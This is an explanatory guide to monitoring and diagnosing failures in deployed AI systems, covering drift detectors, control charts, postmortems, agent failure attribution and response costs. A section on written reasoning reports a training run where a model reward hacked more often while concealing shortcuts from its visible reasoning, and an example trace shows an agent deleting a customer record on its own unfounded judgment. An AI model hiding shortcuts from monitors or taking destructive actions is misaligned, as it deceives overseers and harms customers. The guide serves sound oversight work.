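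*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the opposite error, alarms without harm. The researchers tested two public AI models that look for disease in chest X-rays, altering the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. One monitor tracked the internal numbers a model computes before it answers, and another tracked the answers. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers then changed the internal numbers in six ways designed to leave every answer the same. Only the internal monitor raised an alarm, and it did so all six times.

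Changes in the predicted probabilities were also the best guide to how much a standard error score worsened, while signals from the internal numbers or the raw pixels did no better than assuming an average amount of harm. But an internal signal was the best guide when Badea and colleagues measured harm as a loss of the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, so output monitoring isn't always the right choice. Both models had scored below the minimum accuracy the researchers set beforehand, though two better models later showed the same basic pattern.

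Input alarms can still be useful. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, a monitor that used no labels detected changes in patients' ages, admission routes and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor signalled drift improved its predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, a pandemic changes both inputs and outcomes, which is the easiest case for such a monitor. The best response to an input alarm is to get some labels quickly, for instance by having staff check 200 recent cases by hand.

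### Control charts

The supervisor has labels for 200 answers a week but still has to tell a real decline from chance variation. Factories have long done this with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and mark how far it can move before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Take the launch rate of 4% as the baseline. The chart for the weekly audit then works as follows:

1. At 4%, the supervisor should find 200 × 0.04 = 8 errors in an average week.
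2. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures the usual scatter around that average. Here it is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8 errors.
3. The customary limit lies three sigma above the average, at 8 + 3 × 2.77, or about 16.3 errors.

None of the five weeks comes near 17 errors, so the chart raises no alarm. Each week is unremarkable alone, because even with a steady error rate of 4%, about one week in nine brings 12 errors or more. But over the five weeks together, the supervisor expected 40 errors and found 68, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The chart doesn't detect this because it tests each week separately.

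A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces it to Page in 1954 and notes that engineers can design it to be the best possible detector of small, lasting changes. The insurer first chooses the decline it wants to catch, here a doubling of the error rate to 8%. This choice gives a reference value of 11.6 errors, the count that is equally likely under a 4% rate and an 8% rate. Each week the supervisor subtracts 11.6 from the count and adds the result to the running total. If the total drops below zero, the supervisor resets it to zero so that a long good spell can't hide a later decline. In symbols, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 11.6), where xₜ is the count in week t. The chart signals when S passes a threshold, here 7.

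| Week | Errors | Errors minus 11.6 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 14 | +2.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 13 | +1.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 15 | +3.4 | 7.6 (alarm) |
| 5 | 14 | +2.4 | 10.0 |

The alarm goes off in week four. It shows that the error rate is probably no longer 4%, but it doesn't show whether the rate has reached 8% or why it rose. A new supervisor with stricter standards could produce the same five counts. The insurer can check this by having the supervisor re-mark some answers from launch week, without saying which ones they are.

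*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes the choice of settings as a trade between false alarms and late or missed detection. A threshold of 4 would have given the alarm a week earlier, but it would also go off more often when nothing is wrong. The usual yardstick is the average run length, which SAS, a statistics software company, defines in its documentation as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long while all is well and short after a change. The approximate figures for the insurer's audit are:

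| Rule | Alarm in this case | False alarms at a steady 4% | Average wait if the rate rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | None | One in 6 years | 10 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 | Week 4 | One in 20 years | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | Week 3 | One in 2 years | 5 weeks |

For this small rise, the CUSUM with a threshold of 7 is both faster and more reliable than the three-sigma limit. The advantage disappears for big jumps. If a bad update pushed the error rate to 15%, the supervisor would find about 30 errors on the first Friday, and either chart would show the increase. Reading more answers improves both speed and reliability, and requires only more staff time. For a chatbot that can make a customer lose a claim, a false alarm every two years seems worth accepting for an earlier warning.

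### Looking again and again

The more checks an operator makes, the more false alarms it will get. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the standard figure of one false alarm in about 370 points for a three-sigma chart with limits on both sides. At that rate, weekly audits produce a false alarm about once every seven years, and hourly audits produce one a little over every two weeks. An operator who runs fifty weekly charts like the insurer's, one for each product and region, should expect a false alarm about every seven weeks.

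Ordinary significance tests do worse, because their error rate applies to only one look at the data. If the insurer runs a test with a 5% error rate on fresh data every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several schemes on models whose accuracy had not changed. Repeated testing raised far too many false alarms, while the schemes based on CUSUM stayed close to the intended 5% over the whole monitoring period.

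People also make repeated comparisons without calling them tests. A manager who scans 40 dashboard graphs for one that looks bad is making 40 comparisons. The problem may be real, but the insurer should confirm it on next week's data before acting, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

### Rare failures

An audit of 200 cases will very likely miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers, such as telling a customer to stop taking a medicine. Suppose the insurer checks 10,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no such failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3 in 10,000. At a higher rate, the check would very likely have found at least one failure, but it could easily have found none at a lower rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended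 this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a certain complication. After n cases without one, the rate may still be as high as 3/n. The rule holds for n above about 30.

A chatbot that gives a million answers a month could produce up to 300 of these failures a month even if the audit found none. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the insurer would have to check 300,000 answers without finding a failure. The rule also holds only if the auditors recognise every failure they read. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

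The limit is a poor forecast, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people base further decisions on them. An insurer that plans for 300 failures a month might shut down a chatbot that causes three, and send customers to staff who make the same mistake more often. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the count with whatever else is known, such as the failure rate of similar systems.

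Since nobody can read a million answers, operators often have software flag the suspicious ones. Take a monitor that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, and suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million answers:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 10,000 of them.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the monitor's flags are correct. At three minutes per flag, staff would need about 500 hours to find the 90 harmful answers it flagged, and the monitor would miss another ten. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless answers.

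The number of flags is almost useless for spotting a decline. If harmful answers double to 200, the total rises from about 10,090 to 10,180, which is less than its usual monthly variation. The insurer would have to read a random sample of the flags every month and count the true ones, or run all of them through a second, more accurate check.

When positive cases such as frauds are rare, it is also harder to tell that a model has started missing more of them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) simulated a sudden fall of 20 percentage points in the share of positive cases that a model catches. The detectors detected the fall 19% of the time with about 25 positive cases after the change, and 85% of the time with about 250. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, it takes about 25,000 claims to get 250 frauds.

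### Records that mislead

The calculations so far assume that the records are a fair sample of what happened. Often they are not.

**Outcomes are known for only some cases.** The insurer doesn't learn which of the claims it pays without investigation are fraudulent. For example, 500 investigations might uncover 150 frauds while 49,500 claims go unchecked. The insurer can find out how many frauds the model misses only by investigating some of those unchecked claims too. If a random sample of 300 contains three frauds, the model has missed about 495 and catches fewer than one in four. An estimate based on three frauds is rough (the true share caught could be anywhere from 10% to 60%), but without the sample the insurer would have no estimate. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, because they never see whether those applicants would have repaid.

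**A system can change the outcomes it predicts.** Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and misses another 20 who do become ill. Doctors treat all 100 flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 60 illnesses. The records then show 20 illnesses among the flagged patients and 20 among the others. The model seems to have been right in 20% of its warnings instead of 60%, and to have caught half of the illnesses instead of three quarters. Each prevented illness looks like a false alarm in the records, so any sepsis model that works as intended will look less accurate than it is.

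In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this distortion in simulations where the model stayed the same throughout. Once its alerts had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of illnesses caught was off by about 40%, and the observed share of warnings that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that took these figures at face value might mistake the effect of useful alerts for a decline in the model, and retrain or abandon it.

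The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without and die. When engineers retrain the model on the new records, the predicted chance drops to zero. The model now looks perfectly accurate for this group, because the records don't show which patients would have lived with a machine.

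The cleanest remedy is to withhold the model's predictions for a random group of patients and compare them with the rest. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the tool. Tracking patients' overall health avoids the ethical problem, but health may improve or worsen for other reasons, such as the season or doctors ignoring the alerts. They propose estimating how much the treatment helps and using that to work out what would have happened without the model. In their simulations, this closely recovered the true figures. The method depends on a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and no data can fully confirm that the estimate accounts for everything important. The share of patients without an alert who stay well needs no correction, provided that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

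**Averages can hide problems in small groups.** If 5% of the chatbot's questions are about floods and the error rate for these rises from 4% to 24%, the overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%. In an audit of 200 answers, that is two extra errors, well within normal random variation. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore calls for surveillance by subgroup. The insurer would need a separate sample of, say, 100 flood questions, where the same rise would increase the expected number of errors from 4 to 24. It should choose a few such groups in advance, because checking every possible group causes false alarms, as repeated looks do.

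**Publicity can increase complaints.** After a newspaper report about the chatbot, customers who would have ignored a wrong answer may write in, and complaints can triple while the error rate stays the same. Public collections of AI incidents have the same weakness. One attendee at the NIST workshops called incidents "so dependent on news coverage". Another expected that only unhappy people would answer pop-up surveys. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people stay silent when reporting is too much trouble or when they don't know that they can. A customer who believed the wrong deadline has no reason to complain until the claim fails. Dividing complaints by the number of conversations corrects for heavier use, such as on a busy weekend, but correcting for publicity requires a random audit.

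### How well detectors work

Recent tests of drift detectors have mostly used artificial conditions, and even then the results vary a lot. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) ran five common detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing had changed, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin now with the share before. With 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on 1.6 days, and with 300 or more on almost none.

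Even without drift, a PSI calculated with ten bins averages about 9 divided by the number of cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just under the usual alarm limit of 0.2, so when 14 characteristics are monitored, at least one will nearly always exceed the limit by chance. For 200 cases the average is 0.045.

The other four detectors gave few false alarms, but some missed real changes. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the best detector (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while maximum mean discrepancy did so on almost none. The study used one dataset and five repetitions. Singh concludes that a stricter threshold, the Bonferroni correction, greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it.

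Real data can change even when there is no fault, which makes alarm limits hard to set. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* set its alarm limits on shuffled data, then ran the detectors on real data in their original order. On two of the datasets, between 68% and 99% of the runs ended in an alarm before any fault was inserted, because the data were constantly changing. Limits that allowed for this change removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost unable to notice the inserted faults.

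Even a correct alarm may not improve a model. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested models that learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. They used four kinds of artificial data, with 500 sequences of each kind and one sudden change in every sequence. Detecting severe changes clearly reduced errors. When the change was mild, models that restarted after a correct alarm did worse than models that kept learning, because a restart discards knowledge that is still mostly valid. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector. These results are specific to systems that reset themselves, and most operators can respond less drastically.

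Evidence from live systems is scarce. Naveed and colleagues found 24 offline or controlled evaluations in addition to the nine live ones already mentioned. Most of these evaluations measured detection accuracy or speed, and few looked at whether monitoring helped staff or improved business results. For generative AI, the literature consists largely of claims by companies that sell monitoring tools. In health care, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

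An operator can partly make up for this by testing its own monitor. It can run the monitor on several past months with no known problems and count the alarms. It can then plant a fault in a copy of the records, such as a wrong deadline in 5% of the answers, and see how many weeks the monitor takes to detect it.

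## Finding out why it failed

Once the insurer has good evidence that its chatbot gives more wrong deadlines than before, it has to find out why. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an AI agent often gives no error message at the point where it goes wrong, so investigators may have to start far from the original mistake.

### The procedure in order

For Monday's complaints, the suspects so far are Sunday night's new version and the weekend storm. The insurer can proceed as follows:

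1. Preserve the records and the running version. Staff stop the automatic deletion of Monday's logs and ask the developer to keep Sunday's version available for tests, even if customers no longer use it. This proves nothing by itself, but the later steps depend on it, and the law sometimes requires it.
2. Build a timeline of the first wrong answers, the first complaints and everything else that happened around then. A timeline can rule out a suspect, because a cause can't come after its effect. If the logs contain the same error on Saturday, Sunday's release did not start it. But the timeline can't show that an earlier event caused a later one.
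3. List everything that changed, including the model, the system prompt, the settings, the policy documents, the surrounding software and the mix of customers. The list supplies the suspects.
4. Split the traffic by version and configuration, and compare the error rates. A large difference shows that the errors go together with a version or a setting, although something else may explain both.
5. Reproduce the failure on the preserved version. If it recurs, the conditions of the test are enough to produce it.
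6. Undo one change at a time and repeat the test. If the failure disappears when only one thing differs, that thing contributed to it.
7. Apply the fix and check that the error rate falls in real use. Then put the change back in a test copy. If the failure returns, the insurer can be fairly sure that the problem wasn't just fading on its own, as complaints after a storm would.

Splitting the traffic is cheap and often narrows the search a lot. Suppose that Sunday's version has reached only half of the customers, and that staff check 200 of Monday's answers about deadlines:

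| | Deadlines such as 04/03 | Deadlines such as 25/03 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 wrong out of 50 | 1 wrong out of 50 |
| New version | 30 wrong out of 50 | 1 wrong out of 50 |

The errors are concentrated in the new version, and occur only where a date can be read two ways. (25/03 can only mean 25 March, because there is no 25th month.) The most likely cause is now a mix-up of day and month. The storm seems an unlikely cause, since it would have affected customers on both versions. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of customers are alike. If the developer gave the new version to mobile users first, and mobile users ask harder questions, the insurer has to compare mobile users on the new version with mobile users on the old one.

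Reproducing the failure takes many attempts, because the same question can get different answers. In this example, the new version misreads 04/03 about 60% of the time. A single replay would give the right deadline 40% of the time, and the insurer might wrongly clear the new version. A single wrong answer wouldn't prove much, because the old version also makes mistakes. Twenty replays on each version give much better evidence. If the new version gets 12 wrong and the old one gets 1 wrong, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times. Rarer faults need more replays. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 replays to find a fault that affects 1 answer in 100, and about 300 correct answers in a row to rule it out after a fix.

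Undoing changes can also give confusing results. Here the wrong deadlines disappear if the insurer goes back to the old version, or if it keeps the new version and writes its dates out in words. The failure needs both the new version and the ambiguous dates, so the tests can't single out either one as the cause. If two changes each cause the errors independently, the errors continue when staff undo only one of them. Staff then have to undo changes in combination, and there are 8 combinations for three changes and 1,024 for ten, which is a good reason to release changes one at a time.

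### Three faults in Claude Code

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made after it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, is a postmortem on Claude Code, a tool that programmers use to have an AI model write and edit code. Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March that Claude's responses had got worse. It traced them to three separate changes:

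| Change | Purpose | Effect | Active | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Shorter waits, since the screen sometimes seemed frozen | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster and cheaper resumption | Because of a bug, the model seemed forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
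| Length limits in the system prompt | Less wordy answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, sometimes in the middle of a task. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the servers could no longer reuse text they had already processed.

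Together the three changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, because they affected different users at different times. A programmer who used the default settings for short sessions in March was affected only by the lower effort. A colleague who returned to a session after a long lunch on 30 March was affected by both the lower effort and the memory bug. Between 10 and 16 April neither had any of the three problems, and then the length limits took effect. At first Anthropic also found it hard to distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

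Internal tests missed the three problems for different reasons. Tests of the lower effort setting did show slightly worse results, along with much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but its users disagreed. Anthropic added notices telling users they could raise the setting, but most kept the default, and it finally reversed the change.

The memory bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated changes, an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers and a change to how the tool displays reasoning, also made it hard to reproduce. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the builds meant for customers. They needed over a week to find and confirm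 the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The length-limit instruction capped the model's text at 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the system prompt to see each line's effect, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release. This is weaker evidence than a reproduced bug, because when many tests are run, some will show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one instruction had little downside.

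Anthropic says it could diagnose the problem because users sent in specific, reproducible examples. It has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers, and to test every change to the system prompt on each model separately.

### When engineers can't read the failures

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, also describes three overlapping faults, this time in the servers and software that run its models. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change because it was routine. Investigators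 should therefore include routine changes among the possible causes of a failure.

Meanwhile, a configuration error on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processors, sometimes made the system skip the most likely next word. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

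The misrouted requests also show why engineers need to be careful with replays. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the message before, so an engineer who repeated a question within one conversation would mostly have tested one server. If that server was healthy, even hundreds of correct answers would not have revealed the fault in the others.

In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs, an obstacle that the Claude Code postmortem does not mention. The controls limit how and when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. An operator with similar rules could ask customers who complain for permission to read their conversations.

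Anthropic had measures in place against every identified cause by 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company kept monitoring and closed the incident on 17 September.

### What a trace can establish

Splitting traffic works when thousands of people use a system, but an agent that deletes one customer's record leaves a single trace. The trace shows what happened in which order, which versions were running, and what the software sent to the model and received back. For example, the insurer's trace shows that its agent searched for Thomas Berg, received two entries, wrote that they were "clearly the same person" and sent a delete command. The trace alone doesn't show why the model treated the entries as duplicates, or what the agent would have done with other search results.

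*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces a failed run to a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones adapt to the correction. In symbols, a mistake at step t in run τ is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ corrected at t) = 0, where Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts.

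Testing whether a mistake caused a failure requires running the agent again with the mistake corrected. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading finished traces only reveals correlations. It cites research in which agents often failed to check their work even in successful runs, so finding that mistake in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

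Someone who only reads the log is also likely to blame the wrong step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) observes that the step where an agent carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on it. Shah changes one step, runs the rest of the task repeatedly and compares how often each outcome occurs. The insurer would connect the agent to a copy of the database as it stood on 3 March, so that the test doesn't delete a real record. It would then run the task 20 times from the original search results and 20 times from results that include the two dates of birth. If the agent deletes the entry 17 times in the original runs and twice in the changed ones, the missing dates were part of the cause.

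The unchanged runs matter because a failed task sometimes succeeds by chance when it is rerun. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without any guidance repaired 6.9% of them. If every failed run had that chance of succeeding when rerun, ten replacements that had no effect would still produce at least one success 51% of the time.

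A repair may also succeed at a different point from where the error began. *ReplayRCA* gives a diagnosis credit if the repair works, and notes that the diagnosed cause need not be the earliest one. For example, a screen asking the employee to compare dates of birth would have protected Mr Berg's entry, whatever had misled the agent.

Long tasks are hard to test this way. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes full reruns as costly, and as hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method instead edits the information available to the agent at one decision point. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, but a different choice at that point might still have led to the same failure later.

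### Automatic fault-finding

Reading traces by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the agent responsible and the decisive step in 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, which they settled by discussion.

The researchers next gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for finding the decisive step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, almost none of GPT-4o's answers were right.

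Newer models do better, as the table shows. It includes both failures that arose naturally and failures that researchers caused by planting an error.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each task (Zhang and colleagues) | Natural | 54% | 14% |
| Five models from 2026 (Zheng and colleagues) | Natural, about 9 steps | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| The same five models | Natural, about 29 steps | 57–82% | 25–39% |
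| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | Planted | 85% | 91% |
| RecordRoute | Natural, TraceElephant collection | | 27% |
| RecordRoute | Natural, CatchBench collection | | 37% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on logs from the 2025 study. The percentages for the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 of these logs, so differences between the models mean little. But all five were much better than GPT-4o at finding the step that caused the failure.

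In some of the remaining errors, the model may have detected the right step but not named it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers that smaller models compute while reading a log. For the open model Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model named it in at most 14%. Operators need access to these internal numbers to use this method.

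*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program trained on labelled failures. The program scores each log entry by its words and fragments of words, and picks the highest-scoring one. It found 91% of planted errors but only 27% to 37% of natural ones. It still found 87% of the planted errors when the researchers hid the words that carry the content, so it may rely partly on features that planted errors share and natural ones lack. It also did poorly on agent software that it hadn't seen in training, where it found the right step for 49% of planted errors, no better than always choosing the last step.

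An investigator can still use such a program to decide which steps to read first. In the CatchBench collection, RecordRoute's top three choices included the right step in 78% of cases. Automatic methods are also more useful across many failures than for a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. An insurer with 500 failed tasks could use such methods to decide which agent to improve first, but shouldn't rely on them to settle what happened to Mr Berg.

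Better logs would help both people and programs. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), investigators cannot reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in the 2025 study if they see only what the agents wrote and not what they received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using full traces.

### The model's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is a useful place to start, but it can leave out part of what influenced what the agent did, and training can make these omissions more common.

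Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run involved reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A penalty for shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, so the training discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts as well as from taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model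 to mention them less.

An investigator who searched only the reasoning in that run would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. Operators seldom know whether something similar happened while their supplier trained a model, so they should give more weight to reasoning that mentions a shortcut than to reasoning that doesn't. The written record may also become less complete for technical reasons. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step thinking.

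Later steps evidently depend on the written reasoning, however, because the model worked worse when the memory bug in Claude Code deleted it. An investigator can test how much a particular phrase mattered by removing it, such as "clearly the same person" in the Berg trace, and rerunning the remaining steps several times. Anthropic's alignment researchers also treat reasoning transcripts with caution and check how a model behaves in similar runs and ablations.

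### Acting before the cause is known

How sure the insurer must be of the cause depends on what it plans to do. To block questions about deadlines, it needs evidence of harm but doesn't need to know the cause. Going back to last week's version helps only if the problem comes from something that changed with the new version. Retraining the model is slower and riskier, so it requires even more certainty about the cause.

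A rough calculation is enough to decide whether to roll back. Let p be the probability that the new version is at fault, H the harm that a rollback would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rollback. Rolling back is worthwhile if p × H is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than C/H. If another night of wrong deadlines would cost customers €20,000 and the rollback would cost €1,000, the insurer should roll back if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the new version is at fault. C has to include the loss of any security fixes in the new version.

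Anthropic acted on incomplete evidence in September 2025. It had confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It also rolled back Opus 3 after users described problems that fitted the same fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but rolled that model back too, as a precaution.

The same fault had reached users because of a mistaken diagnosis. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. Engineers therefore need much better evidence about the cause to remove a safeguard than to add one.

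Quick action can also make the cause harder to find. If the insurer restores the old version, edits the system prompt and corrects the policy document on the same evening, it won't know which change helped. That may be acceptable for one night if it has kept a copy of the failing setup and can test the changes separately the next day. If it still can't find the cause, it can let the chatbot draft answers to deadline questions and have staff check each one before the customer sees it. Staff could stop checking after, say, 300 correct drafts in a row, as long as the questions resemble Monday's and include dates like 04/03.

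## Choosing a response

When a system's error rate rises, the operator still has to compare the available responses, because each has its own expenses and errors. The basic rule is to estimate the losses from each response over a stated period, including harm to the people affected, and to choose the response with the smallest total. The estimate must include the fallback, since the staff who take over from a model also make mistakes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) takes a similar approach to retraining. Its method accounts for both the cost of retraining and the model's average performance over a chosen period, while many other methods optimize only for performance.

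### A worked comparison

Suppose a system sorts 30,000 insurance claims a month, each error costs $100, and the error rate has risen from 4% to 8%. The operator could leave the system alone, go back to an older version with a 5% error rate, retrain the model, or have staff do the sorting. Retraining takes 15 days, during which the faulty version keeps running, and then brings the error rate back to 4%. Staff get 6% of claims wrong and cost $4 per claim. Over the next 30 days, the costs are:

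| Response | Cost of the response | Errors | Cost of the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | 2,400 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Roll back | $10,000 | 1,500 | $150,000 | $160,000 |
| Retrain | $40,000 | 1,200 + 600 | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| Suspend, and use staff | $120,000 | 1,800 | $180,000 | $300,000 |

Rolling back is the cheapest option. Suspending the system costs more than leaving the fault alone. Staff make fewer errors than the faulty system, which saves $60,000, but their wages add $120,000. If each error cost more than $200, suspension would be cheaper than continuing. Rolling back would still be cheaper than suspension, because the older version makes fewer errors than the staff.

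The ranking of the options changes with the period. The next table gives their total costs in thousands of dollars and adds the option of rolling back at once and releasing a retrained model 15 days later.

| Response | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 240 | 720 | 2,880 |
| Roll back | 160 | 460 | 1,810 |
| Retrain | 220 | 460 | 1,540 |
| Roll back, then release a retrained model | 185 | 425 | 1,505 |
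| Suspend, and use staff | 300 | 900 | 3,600 |

Retraining has cost the same as the rollback after three months and is $270,000 cheaper after a year. Doing both is best over any period longer than about eight weeks. The yearly figures assume that the retrained model's error rate stays at 4%, which is doubtful for a system whose error rate has just doubled. A manager can favour one option by choosing the period that suits it, so the operator should set the period before calculating the costs.

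So far every error costs the same. Suppose that both versions of the system could also cause a $5 million accident in the coming month, such as a leak of thousands of medical files, and that staff could not. If the probability of the accident is p, rolling back costs $160,000 + p × $5 million, and suspension still costs $300,000. The costs are equal when p is 140,000 / 5,000,000, or 2.8%. If p is higher, the operator should suspend the system, even though it makes fewer ordinary errors than the staff. A company that the accident would bankrupt should suspend at a lower probability, because the calculation treats a certain loss of $140,000 and a 2.8% chance of losing $5 million as equally bad.

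### Restricting the system to the cases it handles well

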